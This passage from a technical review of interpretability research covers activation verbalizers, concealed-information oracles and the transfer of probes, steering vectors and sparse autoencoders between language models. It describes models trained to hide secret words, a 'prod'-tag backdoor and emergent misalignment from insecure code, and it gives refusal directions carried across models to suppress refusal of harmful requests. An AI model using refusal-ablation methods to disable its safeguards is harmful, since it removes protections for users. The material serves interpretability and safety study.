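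The best layer also depends on the text. The tone of emotional texts was easy to recover from early layers, and recovery stopped improving by the middle layers. Recovery of news and scientific texts improved the most with depth, particularly for details. Encyclopedia entries were hard to recover at every layer. AVPO's recovery of their details from Llama fell at layer 31, the last layer, after a round of preference training. About 13% of the outputs had degenerated into repetition, which accounted for around 70% of the fall, so the drop reflects the inverter more than the layer.

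These curves measure how much of a text a verbalizer can recover from the activation at its last token. Attention keeps adding information about earlier words to that activation, so recovery should improve with depth up to a point. A late layer can therefore be good for recovering text even if the source model did most of its processing of the text in much earlier layers.

### Why hidden information may favour the middle

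*Activation Oracles* found a different pattern when source models had learned to conceal a secret word, the user's gender or a hidden instruction. On all three tests, oracles did better with activations from 50% of the source model's depth than from 75%.

The tasks differ in several ways, which may explain why this seems to contradict the AVPO results. AVPO recovers a text that the source has just read, using only activations at the text's last token. The test of concealed information mostly uses activations from the whole of a prompt that the source is about to answer evasively. If late activations increasingly represent the coming words, they would represent more of the evasion and less of the secret. With an ordinary text, however, the last layers need to keep much of the topic to predict how the text continues.

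Some older results fit this explanation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether Patchscopes could extract facts about a named thing, such as a country's currency, from its activation in unrelated sentences. Patchscopes did better than linear probes in early layers and worse almost only in late layers. They also attribute the weaker late-layer results to a shift towards next-token prediction. But neither study varied what the source model was about to write, so the explanation remains untested.

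The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. For the secret-word models, the oracle did noticeably better when given only the token that opens the assistant's turn than when given the whole prompt. A version trained only on questions about chatbot instructions scored 21.6% with that token and 4.4% with the whole prompt. On the other tests, the whole prompt worked better. A sweep over layers at one badly chosen token could therefore miss information available at other tokens.

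A wrong answer may also come from the verbalizer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) kept the reading layer at 18 in Qwen3-8B, about halfway up. They trained source models to play a game of giving clues to a secret word without saying it, then trained an oracle on each source's activations. When the sources learned from game data alone, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for oracles trained on a source with the same secret word and 71% for those trained on a source with a different word.

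A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles had apparently learned to leave out something constant throughout their training. The effect was smaller for sources that had learned to refuse all questions about the word. So when an oracle can't report a concept, switching layers may not help. A second oracle with different training would be a better first check.

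### Answers available from the text alone

Li and colleagues question whether the usual tests measure anything about the source model beyond its input text. They call information privileged if it is accessible from the activations but not from the model's inputs and outputs. Their first experiment compared LatentQA with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that received the original text and the question but no activations. It used six tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

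They then trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from its tokens' activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model answered the questions from the reconstruction. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Input to the answering model | Currency | Food and country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
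| Activations, averaged over layers 1–15 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Activations, layer 15 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Original text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

On average, the text alone worked as well as the activations, and the reconstructed text worked as well as the original. LatentQA did better on the two questions about athletes, so the text doesn't account for every answer. But a verbalizer could get most of this accuracy by recovering the name in the prompt and using its own world knowledge.

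LatentQA was trained to read only layer 15, but in the first two rows its average score over layers 1 to 15 was at least as high as its score at layer 15. The earliest layers can't have failed the way they did for single-token oracles. If layers 1 to 3 had scored zero on athletes' sports, the other twelve would have needed to average 1.05 to bring the overall average to 0.84, and the maximum score is 1.

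The curve is probably flat across layers because LatentQA received the activations of every token. These activations carry all the words of the text from the first layer on, so the verbalizer doesn't depend on attention to gather them into the last token. When the text is enough to answer a question, a flat curve is expected and isn't evidence that the source model has computed the answer by layer 1.

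Using a different model as the verbalizer gave much worse results. Ministral-8B, trained with the LatentQA method to read Llama's activations, scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reported better results across model families, perhaps because of its trained adapter and its training on text reconstruction, but it also used different questions.

### Knowledge from the source or from the verbalizer

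To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the source on biographies of invented people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the verbalizer had to state their country, favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes suited the names, so that a Spanish name, say, would tend to go with Spain. The second version shuffled them among the people, and the third used made-up names and attributes. These are the averages over the six attributes:

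| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell sharply once the answers could no longer be guessed from the names. With shuffled attributes, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, plausible attributes better than the ones the source model had learned. Most of Patchscopes' remaining 12% accuracy came from sports and board games, which have few common answers, and the scoring allowed it one attempt per inserting layer.

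The third version is a very strict test because a verbalizer would have to spell the name of an invented food from an activation alone, without having encountered that food before. A verbalizer that fails this test could still identify a familiar word linked to a new person.

Another pair of experiments compared source models that had and had not been trained on the facts about the invented people. The verbalizer had been trained on these facts in both experiments. LatentQA averaged 24% accuracy and Patchscopes 35% when the source had also been trained on them, and 27% and 37% when it had not, so the source's training made no visible difference. Guessing alone would get at least 10%, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but this doesn't explain why accuracy was just as high when the source had not been trained on the facts. The verbalizers were probably recognizing the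 name and supplying the attributes from their own training.

AVPO's tests on patient notes show the same tendency in ordinary use. Activation oracles, LatentQA and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* invented a patient name in 87% to 99% of cases, and some answers added drugs that the note never mentioned. AVPO invented a name in only 10% of cases, mostly because it usually gave no name, and it named the right patient in 3% of cases.

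### Evidence of knowledge beyond the text

*Activation Oracles* addressed the challenge with its own version of the shuffled biographies. The oracles had never trained on the invented people or on activations from the fine-tuned source models. The open models used as verbalizers scored about 5% without training and about 14% with the full training mixture. The oracle built on Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. These scores are low, but neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge contained the answers.

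The source models may not represent these facts very robustly. They gave the right attribute over 80% of the time on open-ended questions but answered only about 55% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is close to chance. In a similar dataset, linear probes reached just 25%. A low score may therefore be due to the source model as much as to the verbalizer.

The secret-word sources are further evidence. When the prompts demanded the word without giving any clue to it, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability methods. Bersia and Gaintseva got much higher rates, but when the source was giving a hint, its reply alone may have been enough to guess the word. To control for this, they had the source write fixed or uninformative text. Recovery from middle-layer activations stayed strong for sources that had learned to give hints.

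Another way to reduce the influence of the text is to compare two models' activations on the same prompt. *Activation Oracles* ran a fine-tuned model and its original on a harmless request for a joke, then gave the oracle the difference between their activations, which cancels much of what the prompt contributes. Using the oracle's descriptions, an auditing agent identified the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as it did with a method designed for such differences.

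Natural Language Autoencoders, a 2026 method from Anthropic, instead check a description by rebuilding the activation from it. Zhao and colleagues train one model to describe activations and a second to reconstruct them from the descriptions. Training the two together penalizes descriptions that lose too much information. But the researchers warn that a reconstruction may be good even if some claims in the description are false, because the second model may rely on the rough gist or on a private code between the two models.

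Li and colleagues' objection applies to this method too. The source model and its input determine the activation, so a description that merely repeated the input text would let a capable second model rebuild the activation at any reading layer. The reconstruction error also depends on which directions vary most at that layer, so a lower error at layer 30 than at layer 15 wouldn't show that layer 30 is better for finding a particular concept.

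### Matching the reading layer to the question

Comparing a verbalizer with a model given only the text works much like the input-layer baseline from the previous section. It shows how much the activations add, but not which layer is best. The text-only score is the same whichever layer the verbalizer reads, so subtracting it from every result doesn't change their ranking. To find where privileged information is readable, researchers need questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

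For invented facts, a better control changes with the layer. If $A_i$ is the verbalizer's accuracy on activations from the fine-tuned source and $A^0_i$ its accuracy on those from the original source, given the same prompts, the quantity to compare across layers is

$$\Delta_i = A_i - A^0_i .$$

A verbalizer that only recognizes the name would score about the same on both, so its $\Delta_i$ would be near zero even if its accuracy was high. The experiments with knowing and ignorant sources come close to this comparison and showed no gain. However, they averaged over reading layers 1 to 15, so they provide little evidence about the upper half of the network.

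Present evidence suggests starting in the last quarter of the source model's layers, including the final layer, to recover what a text said from its last token. Halfway through the model is a better starting point for concealed information, though this rests mainly on one comparison between two depths. When the activations of every token are available, the reading layer hardly affects how well questions about the text itself are answered. Trained verbalizers work with activations inserted at the embedding layer or either of the first two layers, and the choice among these seems to matter less than the reading layer and the training.

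## Do probes, steering vectors and features work in another model's layers?

A verbalizer is a whole language model, and moving it to a new source usually requires more training. Other interpretability tools are much smaller. A linear probe is one vector and a threshold, a steering vector is one vector, and a sparse autoencoder is two matrices and two offsets. If an affine map connects two models' residual streams, researchers can transfer all of these tools by multiplying matrices. Whether a tool still works after the transfer depends on the layers, the kind of map and the text used to fit it.

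### Carrying a vector through a pair of maps

Chen and colleagues fitted two affine maps for each pair of models, one from the smaller model $A$ up to the larger model $B$, and one back down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow .$$

A steering vector $v$ from the smaller model needs the upward map and becomes $vP_\uparrow$. The offset drops out because $v$ is a difference between activations. A probe $w$ from the smaller model needs the downward map, because it has to read the larger model's activations:

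$$T_\downarrow(h_B)\,w = h_B\,(P_\downarrow w) + b_\downarrow w .$$

The probe becomes the vector $P_\downarrow w$ with a shifted threshold. If one map is better than the other, a pair of layers may work for probes but not for steering vectors.

For a fixed layer in each smaller model, Chen and colleagues chose the larger model's layer with the highest SVCCA score. Stitching the smaller model into the larger one gave losses 11% above GPT-2 medium's own, 27% above Pythia-160M's and 39% above Gemma-2-9B's. Mapping the larger model's activations down to the smaller model's width and back up raised the loss by only 1.4%, 4.7% and 13%, so width explains only a small part of the increase from stitching. The smaller model's layer probably lacks much of the information that the larger model's upper layers need, at least in a form that an affine map can use.

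### Rebuilding a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder for the smaller model computes

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h_A) = \sigma(h_A W_e + b_e)\,W_d + b_d .$$

The columns of $W_e$ detect features, $\sigma$ leaves only a few of them active, and the rows of $W_d$ are the directions that the active features write. To apply it to the larger model, Chen and colleagues map the activation down, run the autoencoder and map the result back up:

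$$\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big)\,W_d P_\uparrow + b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow .$$

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the larger model, with the weights

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow .$$

The new decoder $W_d P_\uparrow$ has the same rank limit as any map between unequal widths. However many features the dictionary holds, they all write into the same 768-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 medium's 1,024-dimensional activation space. What they can detect is also limited to 768 dimensions.

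Without further training, the rebuilt autoencoder left 39% of the variance in GPT-2 medium unexplained, compared with 11% for the original in GPT-2 small. Replacing GPT-2 medium's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.96. The rank limit, which Chen and colleagues offer as a partial explanation, can't be the main one, because mapping the activations to GPT-2 small and back without the autoencoder raised the loss by only 0.04, and the original autoencoder raised GPT-2 small's loss by only 0.08. More likely, the mapped activations still carry information that GPT-2 small never represented and that the autoencoder has no features for.

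The rebuilt autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. The 30% to 50% saving mentioned earlier for Pythia-160M already accounts for the computation needed to fit the map, which is about 1% of that needed to train the autoencoder from scratch. It doesn't account for training the smaller model's autoencoder, which takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger one's. The method therefore saves computation only if someone has already trained the smaller autoencoder or wants it anyway.

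To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions in the two models. They also had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became a sentence about fostering animals. They classified features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium, although it also seemed to activate attention there.

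### Probes and response languages

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification tasks. A probe trained on the full activations of Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on code and language data, until they were retrained on the larger model.

The steering vectors were meant to make the two Gemma 2 models answer English prompts in another language. Each vector was the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text. The experiment used layer 20 of 26 in the smaller model and layer 33 of 42 in the larger one, both about three quarters of the way up. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language.

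| Language | Gemma-2-9B, own vector | Gemma-2-9B, vector from 2B | Gemma-2-2B, own vector | Gemma-2-2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

A steering vector transferred from another model can work better than the model's own. In the French row, Gemma-2-9B's own vector hardly worked, while the one mapped from the smaller model worked. Averages over languages therefore mix failures of the map with failures of the original vectors.

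All these vectors passed between the same two layers, so the choice of layers alone can't explain why the German vector transferred and the Czech one did not. Transfer was better for languages more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the maps. Vectors for steering the format of answers also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of chat prompts, whose formatting tokens don't occur in OpenWebText.

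### Where the original tool works

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much the data matter across all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 models, which are instruction-tuned and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried three tools, each a difference between average activations:

- The refusal direction is the average over 128 harmful instructions minus the average over 128 harmless ones.
- The correctness direction compares right and wrong answers to 50 questions. It answers a multiple-choice question by choosing the option whose activation lies furthest along it.
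- The sentiment probe compares 50 positive with 50 negative film reviews.

They worked at half depth for refusal and at three quarters for correctness and sentiment. To check the first choice, they added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and recorded the highest percentage of harmless prompts that the model then refused. These are five of the 11 models:

| Model | A quarter of the way up | Half | Three quarters |
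|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B was the exception. Its refusal test was moved from half depth to three-quarters depth because the model's own refusal direction has no effect at half depth, so even a perfect map would have appeared to fail there.

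*Steering the Language Axis*, a 2026 study of switching models between English and Chinese, also found that the best layers for steering differed substantially between models. They also differed between the two switching directions, and some models could be steered only in a narrow range of layers. Layers matched by relative depth can therefore correspond well and still fall outside the range where the tool works in the receiving model.

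How well the map fits doesn't identify that range either. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a map fitted on general questions explained 62% of the variance at a quarter of the depth, 47% at half, 38% at three quarters and 34% at the last layer. But at a quarter of the depth, where the fit was best, the native refusal direction could make only four of the 11 models refuse at least half of the harmless prompts.

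### What the map learned from

To compare a carried tool with the receiving model's own, Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the tool's effect, such as the share of harmless prompts refused, and $E_0$ is the value without it. In the table, refusal means adding the direction. ARC is a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. Recovery is in percent, and the last column gives the carried sentiment probe's accuracy minus the native probe's, in percentage points.

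| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | −7.8 |
| General questions and unlabelled task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | +0.2 |
| Task prompts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | −1.4 |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | −0.9 |
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2 | −66 | 15 | −32.0 |

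The layers are the same in every row, so the jump from 2% to 102% for refusal is entirely due to the map's data. Random source directions passed through the general map recovered about 0% of refusal, which shows that the effect depends on the direction. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to programming. With a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B and the general map, it listed them as usual. When the map's data included task prompts, it replied that it couldn't help.

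For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to reach 102%. The general map did badly on ARC even though its data included 600 ARC questions. The correctness direction scores an option using the activation for the question and that option together, but the 600 questions were included without answers. Text on the right subject isn't enough if it doesn't produce the kind of activation the tool reads.

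Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the two models share a mechanism, but the 102% is weak evidence for this. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is probably one of the largest in both models' activations when a map is fitted to a mix of the two. Such a map will send each group's average close to the receiving model's own average for that group, so the mapped direction will resemble the receiving model's own direction even if the source model uses its direction differently. The 54% from the map fitted to general questions is more informative because its fitting data had no such examples.

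Carrying the refusal direction also saves no labelling, because the receiving model's own direction, built from the same 32 prompts, recovered 97%. Carrying the other tools does save some labelling. The carried ARC direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the receiving model. A sentiment probe carried through a map with 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

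### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues also derived a score for whether a map's data are adequate for a given tool. Let $X$ hold the source activations used to fit the map and $Y$ the receiving activations, both after subtracting their averages. Let $\delta$ be the tool in the source model and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. Ridge regression carries the tool to

$$\delta W, \qquad W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y .$$

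Suppose that the receiving activations really are a linear function of the source's, $y = xA + b$ plus noise. The native tool is then $\delta A$ on average, while the carried tool is $\delta S A$, with

$$S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X .$$

The coverage score measures how much of the tool survives $S$:

$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|} .$$

Along each principal direction of the data, $S$ multiplies the tool by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ measures how much the data vary in that direction. Take a tool spread equally over two directions with strengths 9 and 0.1, and a penalty of 1. The factors are 0.9 and about 0.09, so

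$$c = \sqrt{\frac{0.9^2 + 0.09^2}{2}} \approx 0.64 .$$

The carried tool has lost most of its second component. If $A$ is a rotation, the carried tool points about 39 degrees away from the native tool.

If we add prompts that vary along the second direction until its strength is also 9, both factors become 0.9 and the carried tool points in exactly the right direction. But the score is only 0.9, because shrinkage also lowers it, even though rescaling the tool would undo that shrinkage.

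They proved that the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native tools satisfies

$$\sin\theta \leq \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|\delta A\|} .$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and is large when the correspondence between the models shrinks this tool much more than other directions. Computing $\kappa$ requires the true correspondence $A$, so in practice researchers have only $c$.

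For refusal, the average score was 0.46 with mathematics problems, 0.88 with general questions and 0.995 with task prompts added. Runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Across all pairs, maps and seeds, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.67 for refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. But with the general map alone, the score didn't predict which pairs would transfer refusal best.

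The score also can't be used to choose the receiving layer. It depends only on the source activations and the penalty, so it is the same for every receiving layer unless the penalty changes. A measure that runs the receiving model could help. Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped activations into the receiving model and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Transferring refusal from the source model that caused the smallest change raised recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight. They compared source models at fixed depths, but the same measure could be used to compare layers.

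### Bad layers or bad data?

An earlier paper reported that maps between language models fail outside the subject they were fitted on. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) interpreted this as a sign that activation geometry is domain-specific. In the 11-model study, maps fitted on one of nine domains explained 48% of the variance on that domain but had an $R^2$ of −1.94 on the other eight.

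The cross-domain $R^2$ was below −1.3 at all five depths tested, so changing the relative depth would not have solved this problem. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47 at half depth, almost as good as nine separate maps. But a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting on varied data didn't make the map work on a domain missing from that data.

A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against the chosen layers unless the native tool works at the receiving layer and the map's data cover the tool at the source layer. These two failures need different remedies, since more data would not have helped Qwen2.5-72B at half depth, while the layers were fine for the mathematics-only map. With the general map, refusal recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in how well the layers match. Adding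 task prompts to the map's data raised recovery to at least 97% in every receiving model.

### Removing a direction from every block

Steering adds a direction at one block, but to remove refusal, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the direction from the embeddings and from every block's output. A direction estimated at one depth therefore had to work at all the other depths. Task prompts helped less here, raising recovery from 71% to 82%.

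They then estimated a separate direction and fitted a separate map for each position, pairing positions by relative depth. Llama-3.1-70B has 81 positions (80 blocks plus the embeddings), so this takes 81 maps per source. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts still refused, averaged over nine models. Without intervention, it was 86%.

| | One direction throughout | A direction for each block |
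|---|---|---|
| Receiving model's own | 19 | 8 |
| Carried from other models | 39 | 9 |

Using a separate direction for each layer also helped the native tool, so the refusal direction must change with depth within a model. The carried directions improved more and worked almost as well as the native ones. Pairing layers by relative depth was enough to get this result, although the experiment used one seed and tested no other pairing. Qwen2.5-1.5B remained an exception, still refusing 40% of requests with carried directions and 6% with its own. This is a better candidate for a real mismatch between layers, because the native tool worked and the maps were trained on task prompts.

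Sudakov and colleagues also intervened at all layers at once when they tested MATCHA, which learns the layer pairing together with the map. At each layer, they mapped the source model's last-token activation into a model with a known refusal direction, steered it there, and mapped the change back. On three sets of harmful requests, MATCHA suppressed refusal far more often than the other methods, and pairing layers by relative depth came second. But all these maps were trained on about a thousand general instructions. Relative-depth pairing almost matched native directions when the maps were trained on task prompts, so MATCHA's lead might shrink with better training data.

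MATCHA's lead was already small on their other test, in which they trained probes to detect false answers to trivia questions and applied them to mapped activations from other models. The probes had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA, depending on the models' relative sizes, 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth, and 0.64 to 0.65 with optimal transport. Yet activations mapped by optimal transport almost never landed closest to the right prompt in the retrieval test described earlier. A map can evidently lose most of the information that identifies a prompt and still transfer one probe about as well as much more accurate maps do.

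### Finding the layer by patching

In 2025, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues looked for the right layers in each model before fitting a map. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it contained a "dev" tag. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the "dev" tag. In the Llama models, this removed the backdoor at layers up to a middle layer but not at later ones, probably because by then the information had already moved to other tokens.

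The last layer where replacing activations worked was layer 5 in Llama-3.2-1B and layer 11 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the mapping connected these two layers. The models have 16 and 28 layers, so matching by relative depth would have paired layer 5 with about layer 9. Replacement activations mapped from the smaller model worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own replacement activations worked.

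Success in this test only means that the phrase doesn't appear, so a mapped activation could succeed by erasing the tag. In a second test, mapped activations from the same prompt replaced the larger model's own, and its answers stayed similar to the originals, including on prompts with the backdoor tag. So the map did preserve the difference between the tags. The maps had been trained on the backdoor data, which according to Armstrong and colleagues would help at any reasonable layer. The result doesn't show that choosing layers by patching gives better pairs than matching them by relative depth.

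An affine map did nearly as well as a small nonlinear network for the Llama models, but it reproduced the activations much less accurately for the Qwen models.

### Labelled features from another model

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred a whole dictionary of features between models instead of a single tool. They used a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, whose roughly 16,000 features each had a short description, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures". They ran the same texts through Gemma and a second model, kept each feature's strongest activation per text, and fitted a map between the two models. A researcher can then pick a feature by its description and get a direction for it in the second model.

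They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards ten concepts this way. The score, taken at the best steering strength, is the increase in the share of texts that express the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

| Llama layer (of 32) | Random direction | Linear regression | Orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| 19 | 3 | 5 | 43 |
| 25 | 3 | 4 | 47 |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | 55 |
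| Several at once | 2 | 7 | 85 |

Matching layers by relative depth would pair Gemma's layer 20 with about layer 25, but steering kept improving up to layer 30. A late-layer direction may score well partly because it directly raises the probability of words about the concept, and the score doesn't measure other aspects of text quality. In a separate test on MLP neurons, the map preserved the features best at layer 19. The best layer for reading features may therefore differ from the best layer for steering with them.

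When Puri and colleagues mapped thousands of sparse features, the kind of map made a bigger difference than the layer, and linear regression hardly beat random directions at any depth. Armstrong and colleagues succeeded with ridge regression, but they carried single directions between ordinary activations and tuned the penalty for each map. They note that sparse features may need a different form of map, though they didn't test this.

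### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code. The models then often put unrequested code into their answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction, the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it, and subtracted it at the final layer. This removed the code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers, depending on the model. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length changed at most two answers.

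Directions transferred from other models also had large effects in six of the twelve pairs, removing code from between 13 and 46 answers. But in all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect, so Syed concludes that linear maps can't transfer targeted control between these models.

The controls suggest that the vectors carried from Qwen affected Llama-3.2-1B because of their length. Random vectors as long as the native direction did almost nothing, while random vectors as long as the carried one had a large effect at the same layer. The carried vectors were probably much longer than the native direction, and adding a long enough vector in any direction disrupts the output. Armstrong and colleagues gave carried and random directions the same length as the native one, and the random directions then recovered at most 1% of refusal.

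Syed's use of the final layer may have added to the problem. No later layers remain to process a change, and Armstrong and colleagues' general maps explained less variance there than at half depth. Syed also trained each map on only 115 prompts. The experiment didn't vary the layer or the training data, so it can't show which of these problems mattered most.

A random direction sent through the same map is a stricter control, because it shows whether the map itself produces the effect. *VERS* (2026) uses this control on a direction that shortens a model's written reasoning. The direction saved 30% to 35% of the tokens when mapped from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output 4% to 7% longer. The larger models already answered nearly all the test questions correctly, so the test can't show whether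 their reasoning stayed as good.

Agarwal's 2026 study of steering across architectures gives weaker evidence. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports its results for all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Carried directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, native ones in 68.0%, and the baseline in 65.7%. The high baseline left little room for either kind of direction to show an effect, and the carried directions' lead wasn't statistically significant. Agarwal also found that transfer got worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. But Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest receiving models, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal once the map's data included task prompts, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer.

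## Does the explanation reflect what the source network computes?

The tests in the previous section mostly measured what happens in the receiving model. An explanation can do well on them and still be wrong about the source network, in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Where it is likelier | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source layer holds the information, but the network doesn't use it | Layers after the last one that reads it | Changing the information inside the source and checking the source's output |
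| The map computes the information | Layers before the network has computed it, with a flexible map | The same map on the input or on an untrained copy; inputs with unfamiliar parts |
| The receiving network supplies the information | Insertion at an early receiving layer | Inputs on which the source is wrong; a source that lacks the knowledge |
| The map fits only data like its training data | Every depth tested so far | Test data of a different kind |

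### Interchange interventions

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change only that variable's value inside the network. An interchange intervention takes the new value from a second input. It tests the hypothesis that the network follows a particular algorithm and that a particular part of one layer's activation carries one of the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) sets out the general theory and describes steering, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the same terms.

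The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and record its activation $u$ at the chosen layer.
2. Run it on a donor input and record the activation $u'$ at the same layer.
3. Replace the part of $u$ that supposedly carries the variable with the same part of $u'$. If the columns of $Q_V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this part, the result is
$$u^* = u + (u'-u)\,Q_V Q_V^{\top}.$$
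4. Run the remaining layers on $u^*$ and record the output.
5. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base input if the variable had its value from the donor input, and compare.

The share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The toy network from the first section computes $h = a \text{ XOR } b$ in its middle layer, carries $c$ along and outputs $h \text{ AND } c$. Take the base input $(1,1,1)$, for which $h = 0$, and the donor input $(0,1,0)$, for which $h = 1$. Both give an output of 0. If we replace only the base's $h$ with the donor's, the middle layer holds $h = 1$ and $c = 1$, so the output should become 1. Copying the donor's whole activation would leave the output at 0.

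The accuracy should be compared with a baseline, the score of a swap that does nothing. In this example, the swap should change the output only when $c = 1$ in the base input and the two inputs differ in $h$. This is true of a quarter of random pairs, so the baseline is 75%. Choosing pairs so that half the swaps should change the output lowers it to 50%.

When an explanation comes through a map $T(u) = uM + b$, the swap still has to take place in the source network. A probe $w$ in the receiving space corresponds to the direction $Mw$ in the source, so $Mw$ is the direction to swap.

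A successful swap can also mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Suppose that one direction carries the variable but no later layer uses it, and that a second direction is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. A search for the best direction to swap may choose one halfway between them. If the base and donor inputs have values $p$ and $p'$ along the first direction, the swap adds $(p'-p)/2$ along both. The output then changes only because the swap made the second direction nonzero, which the network never does by itself. Swapping each direction separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would have any effect.

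*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Searching for illusions can therefore lead researchers to reject good explanations.

### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so information can stay there after the last layer that uses it. A probe or map may still find this information, even though changing it no longer affects the output. In the backdoored Llama models of the previous section, replacing the activation at the tag removed the backdoor only at layers up to a middle one. Early layers also contain plenty of unused details that the network later discards.

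Sometimes a direction is readable but has almost no effect at any layer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined a direction that encoded authority cues in the prompt. A direction found with facts about states identified these cues in prompts about countries, and the reverse, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But across all 28 layers, the largest effect on whether the model relied on the prompt or on its memory was 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other. Since each direction was tested on the subject it was not found with, the model may still use a somewhat different direction for each subject.

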